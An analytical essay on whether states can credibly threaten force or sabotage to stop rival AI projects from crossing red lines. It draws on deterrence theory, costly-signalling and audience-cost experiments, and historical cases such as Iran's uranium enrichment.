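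In this model, a threat of sabotage is easy to believe but gives the target no assurance, because the sabotage comes whether or not the target respects the red line. The result also depends on sabotage having little downside for the attacker. If the risk of retaliation lowered an attacker's payoff by 2, a lone saboteur would get 2, less than the 3 it would get by holding back. The Prisoner's Dilemma probably describes covert cyberattacks better than missile strikes between nuclear powers.

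### Delaney's estimates

Delaney, writing alone after the exchange with Hendrycks and Khoja, estimated the probabilities for the case in which the United States leads and China sabotages its AI projects. He gives about a 70% chance that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party loses power or China stops being a great power. If China does expect this, he gives about a 60% chance that it will act and delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives about a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

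Delaney estimates a 25% chance that this chain of events will slow AI development by six months or more. That figure covers everything from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes, so it is much higher than the chance of a missile attack on an American data centre. Delaney also treats the steps as largely independent, although he notes that China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to escalate. Accounting for that link could make the figure higher or lower.

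The more relevant figure for a builder deciding whether to cross a line is the chance that China both fears for its position and manages a six-month delay, which is 70% × 60%, or 42%. Even if every such delay counted as stopping the project, 42% would be too low to deter a builder with as much to gain as to lose, who would hold back only if the chance of being stopped were above 50%.

Delaney's doubts about China's willingness to act are mostly political and psychological. Strikes on civilian AI projects are far outside current practice between great powers. China may also trust itself to catch up quickly, perhaps by stealing the finished model. It has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Americans might mistake a serious threat for a bluff. Delaney suggests that Russia might have more reason than China to attack, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI. But he thinks attacks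 on American soil would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan.

### Data centres under fire

Iran's drone attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). Drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates before dawn on 1 March 2026, according to Georgia Tech. Amazon confirmed that direct hits had damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, as Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reported. Amazon also said that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third site in Bahrain. The attacks interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region.

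Iran's Fars news agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because such centres support the enemy's military and intelligence work, a motive unrelated to AI development. Georgia Tech is less sure that Iran was aiming at the site. The American military runs some of its computing on Amazon's cloud, including an AI model that it uses for intelligence, but it is not publicly known whether the strikes disrupted any of it. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* says that Iranian state media threatened a list of American companies on 31 March, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, and that American or Israeli forces reportedly hit a data centre in Tehran the same month.

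These attacks make it harder to argue that governments regard commercial data centres as off limits. But during a war, hitting one more building adds little to W, so the Gulf strikes should worry a builder most if its government is already fighting the threatening state or expects to be soon.

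## How can a state commit itself in advance and show that it means it?

A government that sees only a 10% chance of harm from a rival's AI project would lose more by striking than it would save, and the builder may work this out. The government can change the sum by making it expensive for itself to do nothing. Let B be the price it would pay for backing down after someone crossed its line. Striking then pays when

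k × π × H > W − B.

If H is 100, k is 50% and W is 20, the strike averts an expected harm of 5, so the threat is a bluff unless B is above 15.

Schelling's paradox is that a government gains by giving up its freedom to choose. In a 1956 essay on bargaining, he wrote that a convincing threat should leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other must swerve to avoid a crash. This works only if the other driver sees the wheel go and still has time to react.

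A commitment can leave the government worse off if the threat fails. Suppose it has set B at 18 and the rival crosses the red line anyway. The government would lose 25 by striking (20 from the conflict and 5 for the chance that the project survives) and 28 by backing down, so it strikes. Without the commitment, it would have backed down and lost only 10. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, calls such an outcome "the wrong war". He argues that fear of it has made governments since 1945 very reluctant to tie their hands, and that when they do, they bind themselves as loosely as they can. If he is right, an AI builder should look for the way out of any such commitment, because the threatening state has probably left itself one.

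### Troops, treaties and allies

A tripwire is a force too small to stop an invasion, stationed where an invader would have to kill some of its soldiers. Their deaths would make it hard for the government that sent them to stay out of the war. In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), Reiter and the political scientist Paul Poast argue that small forces are poor deterrents, and that troops sent abroad should be able to shift the local balance of power. They explain in *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough*, published in War on the Rocks, that an attacker who expects to win before reinforcements arrive will still strike.

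No government would let foreign troops guard its data centres. The nearest equivalent is probably the inspectors that the MIRI draft treaty would place there. To start a forbidden run in a monitored building, a state would have to deceive the inspectors or expel them. Expelling them would be hard to miss, so their presence raises d. It raises w much less, because expelled inspectors go home alive and there are no deaths to avenge. Reiter and Poast's objection also applies, because a state that expected to finish training within weeks could expel the inspectors and present a finished model.

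A treaty could raise B by staking a state's reputation on its promise. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, distinguishes two ways institutions might affect what states do, by creating commitments and by serving as costly signals. Reiter is sceptical about the commitments, because he finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded flexibly enough for a member to stay out of an ally's war without violating the treaty. The MIRI draft has a similar gap, because it permits members to attack a forbidden project but does not require them to, so a member could do nothing without breaking a promise.

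The drafters could turn the permission into a duty, and a parliament could pass a law ordering its government to respond. But someone would still have to rule on whether the line had been crossed, and evidence about a hidden training run will usually be unclear enough for a reluctant official to rule that it had not.

Allies can also give a state more to lose by not enforcing its red line. A government might persuade its allies to give up their own advanced AI projects in return for a promise to stop its rivals' projects. If it then let a rival cross the line, the allies would have given up their projects for nothing and might start to doubt its promises to defend their territory. Reiter thinks alliances matter mainly because they let armed forces prepare together in peacetime. For an AI red line, that would mean shared intelligence and nearby bases, which raise d and k. But an ally close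 to the target might expect retaliation against its own cities, and would then argue against a strike.

### Handing the decision to a machine

The most extreme commitment is a machine that carries out the threat by itself. The Soviet Union came close with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone had activated it, it used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it would have passed authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, who would still have made the decision.

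An automatic system for enforcing an AI red line might watch satellite images and electricity use, and launch missiles at any data centre that seemed to be running a forbidden training job. A training run is much harder to recognise than a nuclear explosion, because a building full of chips may look much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Even a well-designed trigger can fail. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an incoming American attack, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it to be a false alarm and did not pass it on. An automatic system would have no officer to make that judgement, so a false alarm would send missiles into a country that had respected the line, and that country would probably fire back. If real crossings were rare, even an accurate detector could raise more false alarms than true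 ones.

People seem to find automatic threats more believable, though the evidence is mixed. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened a nuclear launch if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Some read that Putin would make the final decision to launch, and others that a computer would.

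Respondents thought nuclear use 12.3 percentage points more likely when a computer was in charge, and the share who strongly opposed defying the threat rose from 10.9% to 20%. Respondents also put the risk of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher. A second survey, which used milder wording with about 1,060 people, again found the automatic threat more credible but found no significant change in willingness to defy Russia. The researchers then surveyed 117 members of the British Parliament, who put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not a computer was in charge, but were about 9 points less willing to defy the automatic threat.

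Everyone who read the scenario was told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat and that the automatic system was switched on. A real government would have to prove this to a suspicious rival. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might push a target to give in, which is plausible if giving in ends the crisis. But an AI red line might have to last for years, and a state that complied would still face the risk of an accident from the automatic system.

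Some law also stands in the way of automating an attack. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the American defence act for 2025 calls for keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions, though this does not cover conventional missiles. A safer design would automate something reversible, such as a halt to chip exports, so that a false alarm would cost some money and require an apology. But such a mild penalty would deter only a builder with little to gain from crossing the red line.

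### What a signal has to cost

A government may already be resolved to strike, in which case it needs only to show its resolve. Saying so does little to convince a builder, because a government that would never strike can just as easily make the same announcement.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of cost that could make a signal informative. Leaders tie their hands by doing something that will be costly only if they later back down. The standard example is a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning. Leaders sink costs by taking on an expense at the start that they cannot recover whatever happens, such as the expense of mobilising troops.

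A sunk cost can separate the two kinds of government, as the earlier numbers show. One government puts π at 10%, so it expects to lose 10 if nobody stops the project. The other puts π at 50%. It would strike if it had to, and would still expect to lose 45 (20 from the conflict and 25 from the chance that the strike fails). Suppose a deployment costing 15 would persuade the builder to stop. The second government would pay 15 to avoid losing 45, but the first would rather accept its loss of 10. A builder who sees the deployment can therefore conclude that it comes from the second government. Any cost between 10 and 45 would work, provided that both governments know the builder will respond.

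Unlike a leader who sinks costs, one who ties hands loses nothing if the threat succeeds. Fearon concludes that leaders should generally prefer tying hands, although it brings a greater risk of war. In his model, leaders do not bluff with either kind of signal. Reiter thinks real leaders prefer to sink costs, which leaves them free to stay out of the fight.

### What experiments have found

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs fall due over time whatever the state does, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are paid up front, but the state can offset them by carrying out its threat. For example, weapons bought in advance would make a later war cost less.

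Quek tested all four in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited online. Each participant read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that the threat had cost X either 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | When X pays | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
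| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk | Already paid, for good | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, if X backs down | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | Over time, whatever X does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | Already paid, but X recovers it by carrying out the threat | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Large sunk costs, tied hands and reducible costs all made the threat more believable. The rise for instalment costs was not statistically significant. A small cost of 2 helped only when it was reducible. The other kinds did no better at that level than a threat with no cost, perhaps because a small cost suggests that the sender was unwilling to accept a large one.

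The wording also mattered a great deal. Average scores for the four free threats ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, a gap larger than the effect of a high sunk cost, so the general pattern deserves more trust than the exact effect sizes. The free threat was credible to 54% of those who read the sunk-cost version, which is more than theory might suggest. People with no stake in the outcome may be inclined to believe threats.

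In experiments from 2016, Quek had people play a game for money. Players with more resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, but the other players gave way just as often whether or not they received one. The signal cost 2 out of 10, so this fits the later finding that signals with small costs have little effect.

Politicians may read signals much as the public does. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment on members of Israel's Knesset and found that both of Fearon's signals made resolve look stronger to leaders and to ordinary citizens. How credible the leaders found a signal depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, but not on their military or political experience. Two members of the same Chinese leadership could plausibly disagree about what the same American deployment meant.

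### Signals about an AI red line

Publishing a plan that names the line and the response takes little money or effort, so it adds credibility only through the embarrassment of backing down later. Exercises cost more, but armed forces hold them anyway, so they are weak evidence of a commitment to enforce the line. Moving bombers or submarines within range is expensive and also raises k, but China could not easily tell whether the forces were there to enforce a limit on AI, because it would expect American forces in the western Pacific on account of Taiwan.

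A builder would learn more from spending that makes sense only for a government expecting a fight over AI. Quek describes a precedent from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. Just before proposing a settlement, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev received a report that American hospitals were preparing for casualties. These steps would have reduced American losses in a war without making the United States more likely to win.

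A government planning to strike a rival's data centre would expect retaliation against its own, so it might disperse its chips and protect its power supply first. But a rival could interpret this construction as preparation to cross the line.

Acting frightened is unlikely to be enough to make a threat believable. Reiter finds that when Mao, Khrushchev and Richard Nixon tried to seem mad, observers dismissed it as an act. They would probably also dismiss a leader who claimed to fear extinction from AI while American companies trained larger models every few months.

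Limiting the state's own AI projects would be far more convincing. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, so a president who paused would be giving up most of the lead. Few presidents would do that unless they believed the technology was dangerous. A government that feared only a rival's dominance would have no reason to pause, since it would want to win the race itself. A pause could therefore show a builder both what the threatening state feared and how much it feared it.

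### Weapons that work only in secret

A state can easily convince others that it would launch a covert cyberattack, because it would lose little by doing so, but it is very hard to use such an attack as a warning. Green and Long (2017) explain in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that a missile still works after the enemy learns of it, while a cyber capability may depend on a flaw that the enemy can repair once it knows about it. They cite alleged American techniques for disabling North Korean missiles before launch, which North Korea could defeat if it knew which weaknesses the techniques exploited.

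In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. A spy ring told the Soviets, who developed countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover some of the ability.

A government with such a weapon deters nobody if it keeps the weapon secret. If it only claims to have the weapon, the target may well doubt it, and if it demonstrates the weapon, the target learns what to fix. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could duplicate it and if they doubt that the adversary can counter it. A single hidden route into an AI company's network seems to meet neither condition, since it may be the only one and engineers could close it quickly. An attacker with many separate routes could reveal one and still have the others.

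Deception can sometimes get round this. Green and Long report that in the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while misleading them about how. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. A state could similarly let a rival know that it had interfered with a data centre without revealing its method, but the rival's engineers would then search the whole site, and every weakness they repaired would lower k. So the threats a builder can check for itself are mostly threats of missile attack, which are also hard to believe because the attacker would suffer too if it carried them out.

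### Promising not to strike

These measures can also change C, the loss that a builder expects even if it stays behind the line. Let q be the chance that a state which stays back gets hit anyway, and suppose that the hit would cost it L. Then C is qL, and the critical probability becomes

p* = (G + qL) / (G + L).

With G and L both at 10, p* is 70% if q is 40%, and 100% if the target feels certain of being struck.

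A signal can therefore undo part of its own effect. If bombers arriving nearby raise both p and q by 20 points, p* rises by 10 points in this example, which cancels half the gain. A commitment to respond only after a crossing raises p without changing q. This is another reason to avoid automatic systems, since a false alarm could trigger an attack on a state that has complied.

Whether a target believes an assurance also depends on its existing opinions. *Price of Peace* examined this with two survey experiments on Americans, centered on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. It starts from the idea that people accept information that fits their beliefs and dismiss the rest, which affects how they interpret even costly signals. A Chinese official who already expects Washington to attack might explain away much of its restraint.

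A state that races ahead while forbidding others to do so may still make a believable threat, because a government bent on winning has a strong reason to sabotage its closest competitor. But it cannot offer safety to those who obey. If the target expects the threatening state to build the forbidden system itself, complying means losing slowly, and C may be as large as L. Such a state might succeed in forbidding something that it visibly isn't doing. For example, it could warn against an intelligence recursion if it let inspectors confirm that its own laboratories were not running one, but it could hardly forbid large training runs while its own companies were announcing them.

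Self-restraint also has a drawback. If the threatening state pauses, a rival that cheats would face no competition, so G rises. Suppose C falls from 10 to 0 and G rises from 10 to 14, with L at 10. The critical probability then drops from 100% to about 58%. In this example the pause still helps, though less than if G had stayed at 10.

### A pledge of restraint

Mazarr would replace the threat with a mutual promise not to attack AI projects. He wants Washington to make this promise official doctrine and be somewhat open about its posture. He also suggests cooperation against dangers both countries fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and restraint in using new AI capabilities so that they do not look like tools of subjugation. He calls this approach "Resilient Equilibrium".

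He disputes the comparison between MAIM and Cold War deterrence. He argues that peace held in the Cold War because each side could retaliate after any first strike, whereas MAIM makes the threat of a first strike permanent. He also points out that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could block an attack, so the threat gives a builder some reason to hurry.

A state can easily pledge not to attack without meaning it, just as it can make a threat without meaning it. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to settle the matter, and sees promises as a basis for further steps. His plan relies more on other measures. He wants the United States to hide, disperse, defend and duplicate its AI infrastructure so that a preemptive attack would fail, and to keep investing so that it never falls far behind. If both countries did this,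 each would have less to fear from a broken promise.

Some of these measures conflict, since data centres hidden from attack are also hard for a rival to inspect. Continued investment would do little to calm a government that feared falling behind. A full pledge not to strike would also rule out an AI red line backed by force. The two countries could instead promise not to strike unless the other crossed a stated limit, which would give some protection to a country that complied. Mazarr sees no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack, so he would probably doubt that they could find such a limit.

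## Would a leader pay at home for backing down?

A leader can most easily raise B, the penalty for backing down, by making the threat in public, so that voters can punish a retreat. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost. If American voters would turn on a president who ignored a crossed AI red line, a Chinese AI builder has more reason to believe the president's threat to attack.

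### How a public threat traps the leader who makes it

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance between two leaders. At every moment each can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers a domestic penalty, called an audience cost, which grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. Eventually the leader would rather fight than back down. The other side can see this and should give way, unless its own leader has also reached that point. If both reach it before either learns how determined the other is, they may go to war over something neither would have fought for at the start.

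In the earlier example, a government that saw a 10% chance of harm from a rival's AI project was bluffing unless B exceeded 15. Suppose B starts at zero and rises by 1 for each week of public dispute. The government becomes willing to strike after 15 weeks. This takes five weeks if angrier voters make B rise by 3 a week, and 30 weeks for a dictator whose B rises by 0.5 a week. Fearon concludes that the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, and that democracies can therefore signal their intentions more credibly.

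A training run may not last long enough for this to work. The 100-day run in the earlier example lasts just over 14 weeks. At 1 point a week, the first government would still be bluffing when the run finished, even if it had protested from the first day.

### What voters told researchers

Leaders who expect to be punished for empty threats avoid making them, so history contains few of the cases in which the punishment would have been worst. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, got around this problem by running experiments within opinion surveys. In one, which he also describes in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (2009), 1,127 American adults read that a country had sent its army to take over a neighbour. Half read that the president stayed out, and the other half read that the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing. The invader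 won in both versions.

Disapproval was 33% among people whose president stayed out and 49% among those whose president made the empty threat, so the audience cost was 16 percentage points, give or take 6. Tomz and three students also tried a similar scenario on 47 British members of parliament. Among those who read about an empty threat, 59% expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15% of those whose prime minister stayed out. The sample was small, but the gap suggests that politicians expect to lose public approval if they bluff.

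These comparisons show what a leader loses by making a threat and abandoning it. But once a rival crosses the line, the leader can't take back the threat and must choose between fighting and backing down. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger 2016) compared those two choices by adding a president who made the threat and then fought. On a seven-point approval scale, the president who backed down scored 1.36 lower than the one who stayed out. The president who carried out the threat also scored 0.56 lower than the one who stayed out, apparently because some people dislike belligerence. The remaining 0.80 was punishment for inconsistency, and only this part counts toward B.

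*The Generalizability of IR Experiments* later repeated the experiment in seven democracies with about 21,000 people. It also asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, their support for attacking the nuclear sites of a hypothetical country developing nuclear weapons. The results are below.

| Country | Backing down, compared with staying out | Threatening and fighting, compared with staying out | Backing down, compared with fighting | Support for attacking nuclear sites |
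| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | −0.87 | −0.07 | −0.79 | 3.0 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.42 | 2.6 |
| India | −0.29 | +0.53 | −0.82 | 3.8 |
| Israel | −0.75 | −0.55 | −0.20 | 4.0 |
| Japan | −0.65 | +0.08 | −0.73 | 2.3 |
| Nigeria | −0.52 | +1.44 | −1.96 | 3.3 |
| United States | −0.64 | +0.38 | −1.02 | 3.4 |
| All seven | −0.66 | +0.19 | −0.85 | 3.2 |

Leaders lost approval everywhere for being inconsistent, though the average loss of 0.85 was less than half a standard deviation. Reactions to belligerence were mixed, because hawks reward it and doves punish it. Israelis were the most supportive of attacking nuclear sites and the least bothered by a broken threat. These two findings come from different scenarios, but they suggest that an Israeli threat against a nuclear site would be believable mainly because voters would want the attack, whatever their leader had said beforehand.

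The nuclear question is a rough guide to how people might feel about striking an AI project. It probably overstates support for such a strike, since people already fear nuclear weapons and the imaginary country didn't have any yet. Average support rose from 3.2 to 3.75 when the question was about joining an international mission to stop the weapons programme, which is somewhat encouraging for a treaty like the MIRI draft.

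There are two reasons to think the experiments make B look too large. First, a real strike could start a war, and voters might punish a leader for that too. Trager and Vavreck (2011) object in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz never weighed audience costs against the political cost of going to war.

The second is that people may be reacting to the outcome. According to *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, most of the measured penalty arises because voters think a leader who failed to get what they wanted is incompetent. An experiment described in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, also found that Americans think less of foreign leaders who back down. They would have little reason to do so if they were only protecting their own country's reputation. A president who let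 China build a forbidden AI system might look incompetent with or without a public threat. If so, voters would push the president towards a strike anyway, and announcing the red line would add less pressure than the experiments imply.

### Retreating with a reason

In the summer of 2014, *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) gave 2,226 Americans recruited online a scenario much like Tomz's. In some versions the president changed course, either giving no reason or citing new information about the national interest, with military experts agreeing.

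| What the president said at first | What the president did | Approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | 53% |
| Would send troops | Backed down | 29% |
| Would send troops | Backed down, citing new information | 65% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops, citing new information | 51% |

A president who backed down without a reason was 24 points less popular than one who carried out the threat. A president who backed down with a reason was 12 points more popular, so B would be negative on these figures. An earlier experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz, whose wording Levy and colleagues borrowed, gave a weaker result. Approval was 39% for a president who backed down on new information and 33% for one who had never got involved, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a follow-up by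 Levy and colleagues, new intelligence and expert agreement each reduced the loss of approval for inconsistency on their own. *Is There a Trump Effect?*, which tested named presidents, found that both Trump and Obama could reduce this loss by saying that retreat was in America's interest.

The last two rows of the table cover promises not to attack. A president who pledged to leave foreign AI projects alone and then bombed one would lose about 12 points by this measure, half the loss for backing down from a threat without explanation. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a 2021 repeat of the experiment, which again found a penalty for abandoning a threat but none for abandoning a promise to stay out. A target state should therefore not rely on American voters to hold a president to such a promise.

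### Retreats in real crises

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders rarely made threats clear enough to commit themselves to act. They preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences", which left them free to decide later what counted as a violation and how to respond. Snyder and Borghard also found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Voters who punished a retreat had usually wanted a hard line before the leader said anything.

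Fearon's model would predict part of this, since leaders who fear punishment should avoid bluffing. Snyder and Borghard accept that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but think they do so mainly because empty threats are bad policy, and that embarrassment at home is a minor reason. A leader who thinks this way would also avoid announcing a precise AI red line without a strong intention to enforce it. A builder could therefore still learn something from a precise public threat, even if voters never punished leaders for backing down.

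The historian Marc Trachtenberg studied crises between great powers that ended without war and involved at least one democracy. According to the political scientist Branislav Slantchev, Trachtenberg argued that opponents ignore even the public commitments that democratic leaders do make, and that other factors explain the outcomes better. Slantchev (2012) replies in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* that Trachtenberg overlooked nearly two decades of improvements to the theory and that much of his evidence is unpersuasive. He adds that the theory makes no claim about which kinds of government face audience costs. The mathematics does depend only on the size of the cost, but Fearon himself gave democracies as his example of a strong audience.

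*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* also offers statistical evidence on the other side. It estimates individual countries' audience costs from their behaviour in real disputes. It finds that higher costs make a country more willing to start a dispute, because they commit it to standing firm and push its opponent to back down. They also discourage others from starting disputes with it, so higher costs everywhere would mean more peace overall. But inferring the costs from behaviour can't show that leaders were thinking about voters.

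For AI, the most damaging of these criticisms is probably that foreign governments don't notice audience costs. Snyder and Borghard argue that authoritarian leaders especially don't see these costs the way the theory assumes. The prospect of angry American voters doesn't make a threat more credible if officials in Beijing expect the White House to explain away a retreat.

### Leaders who face no election

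When Tomz asked British members of parliament whether a democratic leader or a dictator was more likely to lose power after backing down, 46% chose the democratic leader, 32% chose the dictator and 22% saw no difference. With only 75 interviews, the gap between the first two could be due to chance. Several members pointed out that a dictator has nobody to share the blame with and depends on looking strong. Unlike a defeated prime minister, who can retire, a dictator who loses power may also be killed.

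In a one-party state, a leader who backs down has most to fear from his own colleagues. Soviet leaders removed Khrushchev in 1964, two years after he withdrew the missiles from Cuba, and Cuba was among their complaints. But the risk of removal makes a leader's threats more credible only if foreigners can see that risk, and outsiders know very little about what China's senior leaders would hold against Xi Jinping.

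Nationalist protest is easier to see. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argues that Beijing can show resolve by allowing protests against a foreign country, since the protesters may turn on a government that gives in, and can show restraint by preventing them. It allowed protests in 1999, after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and prevented them in 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter. Snyder and Borghard think this stretches the idea of an audience cost, because the crowd is angry about the insult and would be just as angry if its government had never made a threat.

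Protest seems more useful to China for backing up an AI red line when China is the target than when it is making the threat. It is easier to imagine crowds gathering outside the American embassy after a strike on a Chinese data centre than over a training run in Texas.

China also has a reputation for empty threats. In Russian, "China's last warning" is a proverbial phrase for one. It goes back to around 1960, when Beijing issued hundreds of formal warnings about American ships and aircraft near its coast, with little result. Such warnings are one reason Delaney doubts that Washington would believe a Chinese threat over AI. The warnings do not seem to have harmed China's leaders much at home, so an American analyst would have little reason to think that domestic pressure would stop Xi from backing down from a similar threat.

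But ignoring Chinese warnings has also hurt the United States. In October 1950 China's premier, Zhou Enlai, warned through the Indian ambassador that China would intervene in Korea if American troops crossed into the North. American officials discounted the message, and Chinese troops were fighting American forces within weeks. A Chinese warning about AI would deserve more attention if it came with visible military preparations or small acts of sabotage.

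### Would voters notice a training run?

Voters can watch an invasion on the news, but most would learn of a training run above 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the MIRI draft treaty, only if their own government told them. A government that did not want to strike could keep the intelligence secret. An opposition party or a leaker might expose the inaction, but would then have to explain to the public why exceeding the limit mattered.

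If the news did come out, the president would have plenty of excuses. Snyder and Borghard list the ones leaders have used before, and nearly all of them fit AI:

- The rival's act was not the kind that the threat covered. Perhaps the company had fine-tuned an old model, or analysts had overestimated the number of chips.
- The threat has already been carried out cheaply, for instance through new export controls.
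- The response will come later or by other means, such as more money for American AI.

A president could also hand the decision to the legislature, as Obama did in 2013 after Syria crossed his red line on chemical weapons. Very few voters could show that an excuse was false, because the evidence about a training run would be technical and mostly secret.

Suppose voters would impose a penalty of 18 on a leader who clearly let a rival cross the line, and let s be the chance that they learn of the crossing and reject the leader's excuses. The expected penalty, B, is then 18s. The government that saw a 10% chance of harm needed B to exceed 15, so s would have to be above 83%, which seems far too high for a training run. A government that saw a 30% chance of harm would need B to exceed only 5, so s would only have to be above 28%. Audience costs might therefore tip a government that was already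 close to striking, but they are unlikely to make an indifferent government's threat believable.

The subject's obscurity might sometimes make a threat more believable. In an experiment on trade agreements, Chaudoin (2012) found that people with firm views on trade, for or against, reacted little when they learned that their leader had broken an agreement. Only those without an opinion cared about the inconsistency. Many voters may have no settled view on limits to foreign AI training, and they might judge a president simply for breaking his word. But they are also probably the least likely to hear that he broke it.

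Voters with firm views might welcome a retreat. Delaney thinks the American public cares little about achieving a decisive advantage through AI but would care a great deal about avoiding nuclear war if it seemed a real possibility. A president who declined to bomb a Chinese data centre could tell voters that he had kept them out of a war with China.

A public threat also affects how the target's leaders look at home. If they stop a training run after a public ultimatum, they may seem to have surrendered, which adds to C, the loss from staying behind the line. If that raised C from 0 to 4, with G and L both at 10, the publicity would have to make the threat 20 percentage points more believable to offset the added loss. Delaney notes that a government can disguise a retreat by saying it slowed down because of its own safety worries, and that excuse is easier to use if the threat came in private.

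### How to measure the price for AI

Ordinary opinion polls are a poor guide to audience costs because they ask about policy. Someone who tells a pollster that governments should ban superintelligence, or bomb data centres to enforce a ban, might still forgive a president who looked at doubtful evidence and held back. The experiments described above do measure how people judge a leader who backs down, but they mostly concern invasions.

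Researchers could adapt Tomz's design to compare the audience cost of backing down over an invasion with that of backing down over an AI training run. Half the participants would read that a rival had invaded its neighbour, and the other half that it had started a training run above a stated limit. In each half, some would read that their president stayed out and others that the president threatened force and then backed down. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two audience costs, researchers would need about 780 people in each of the four groups, or a little over 3,100 in all.

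Some further groups could read about a president who carried out the strike and suffered retaliation, and others about one who backed down because the evidence was unclear. Researchers could also vary how people learn that the red line was crossed, since a leaked report that the government disputes may provoke much less anger than an official announcement. They would need to give the same scenarios to officials or security analysts in the target state and ask how they think voters in the threatening country would react. Those answers would bear most directly on w, the target's estimate of the chance that a strike would follow.

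## What happened when states drew red lines around weapons programmes?

Most research on audience costs uses hypothetical crises. Governments have also made real threats over other states' weapons programmes, and in three cases it is fairly clear what the target did next. In 2012 Israel drew a red line over Iran's uranium, and the United States drew one over Syria's chemical weapons. Between 2003 and 2006 American officials said they would not tolerate a nuclear-armed North Korea.

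### Iran stays under the line

To make a bomb from uranium, a state has to raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 from 0.7% to about 90%. Reaching 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work. In *The Red Line*, a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2012, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the world should stop Iran before it had enough uranium enriched to 20% for one bomb. He didn't specify an amount, but analysts generally put it at about 240 kg.

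Netanyahu chose this point because Israel could see it and hit it. Enrichment needs thousands of centrifuges in very large plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, regularly published figures on Iran's stock of enriched uranium. The detonator could come from a workshop the size of a classroom, which Israel might never find. In terms of p = d × w × k, he put the line where d and k were highest.

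Inspectors counted about 91 kg of Iranian uranium enriched to 20% in August 2012 and about 186 kg a year later. Iran had made roughly twice that much, but the rest no longer counted because Iran had turned it into material for reactor fuel. Netanyahu (2013) conceded in *PM Netanyahu addresses UN General Assembly* that Iran had been "very careful not to cross that line", but said it had installed thousands more centrifuges in the meantime and was preparing to cross it quickly when it chose.

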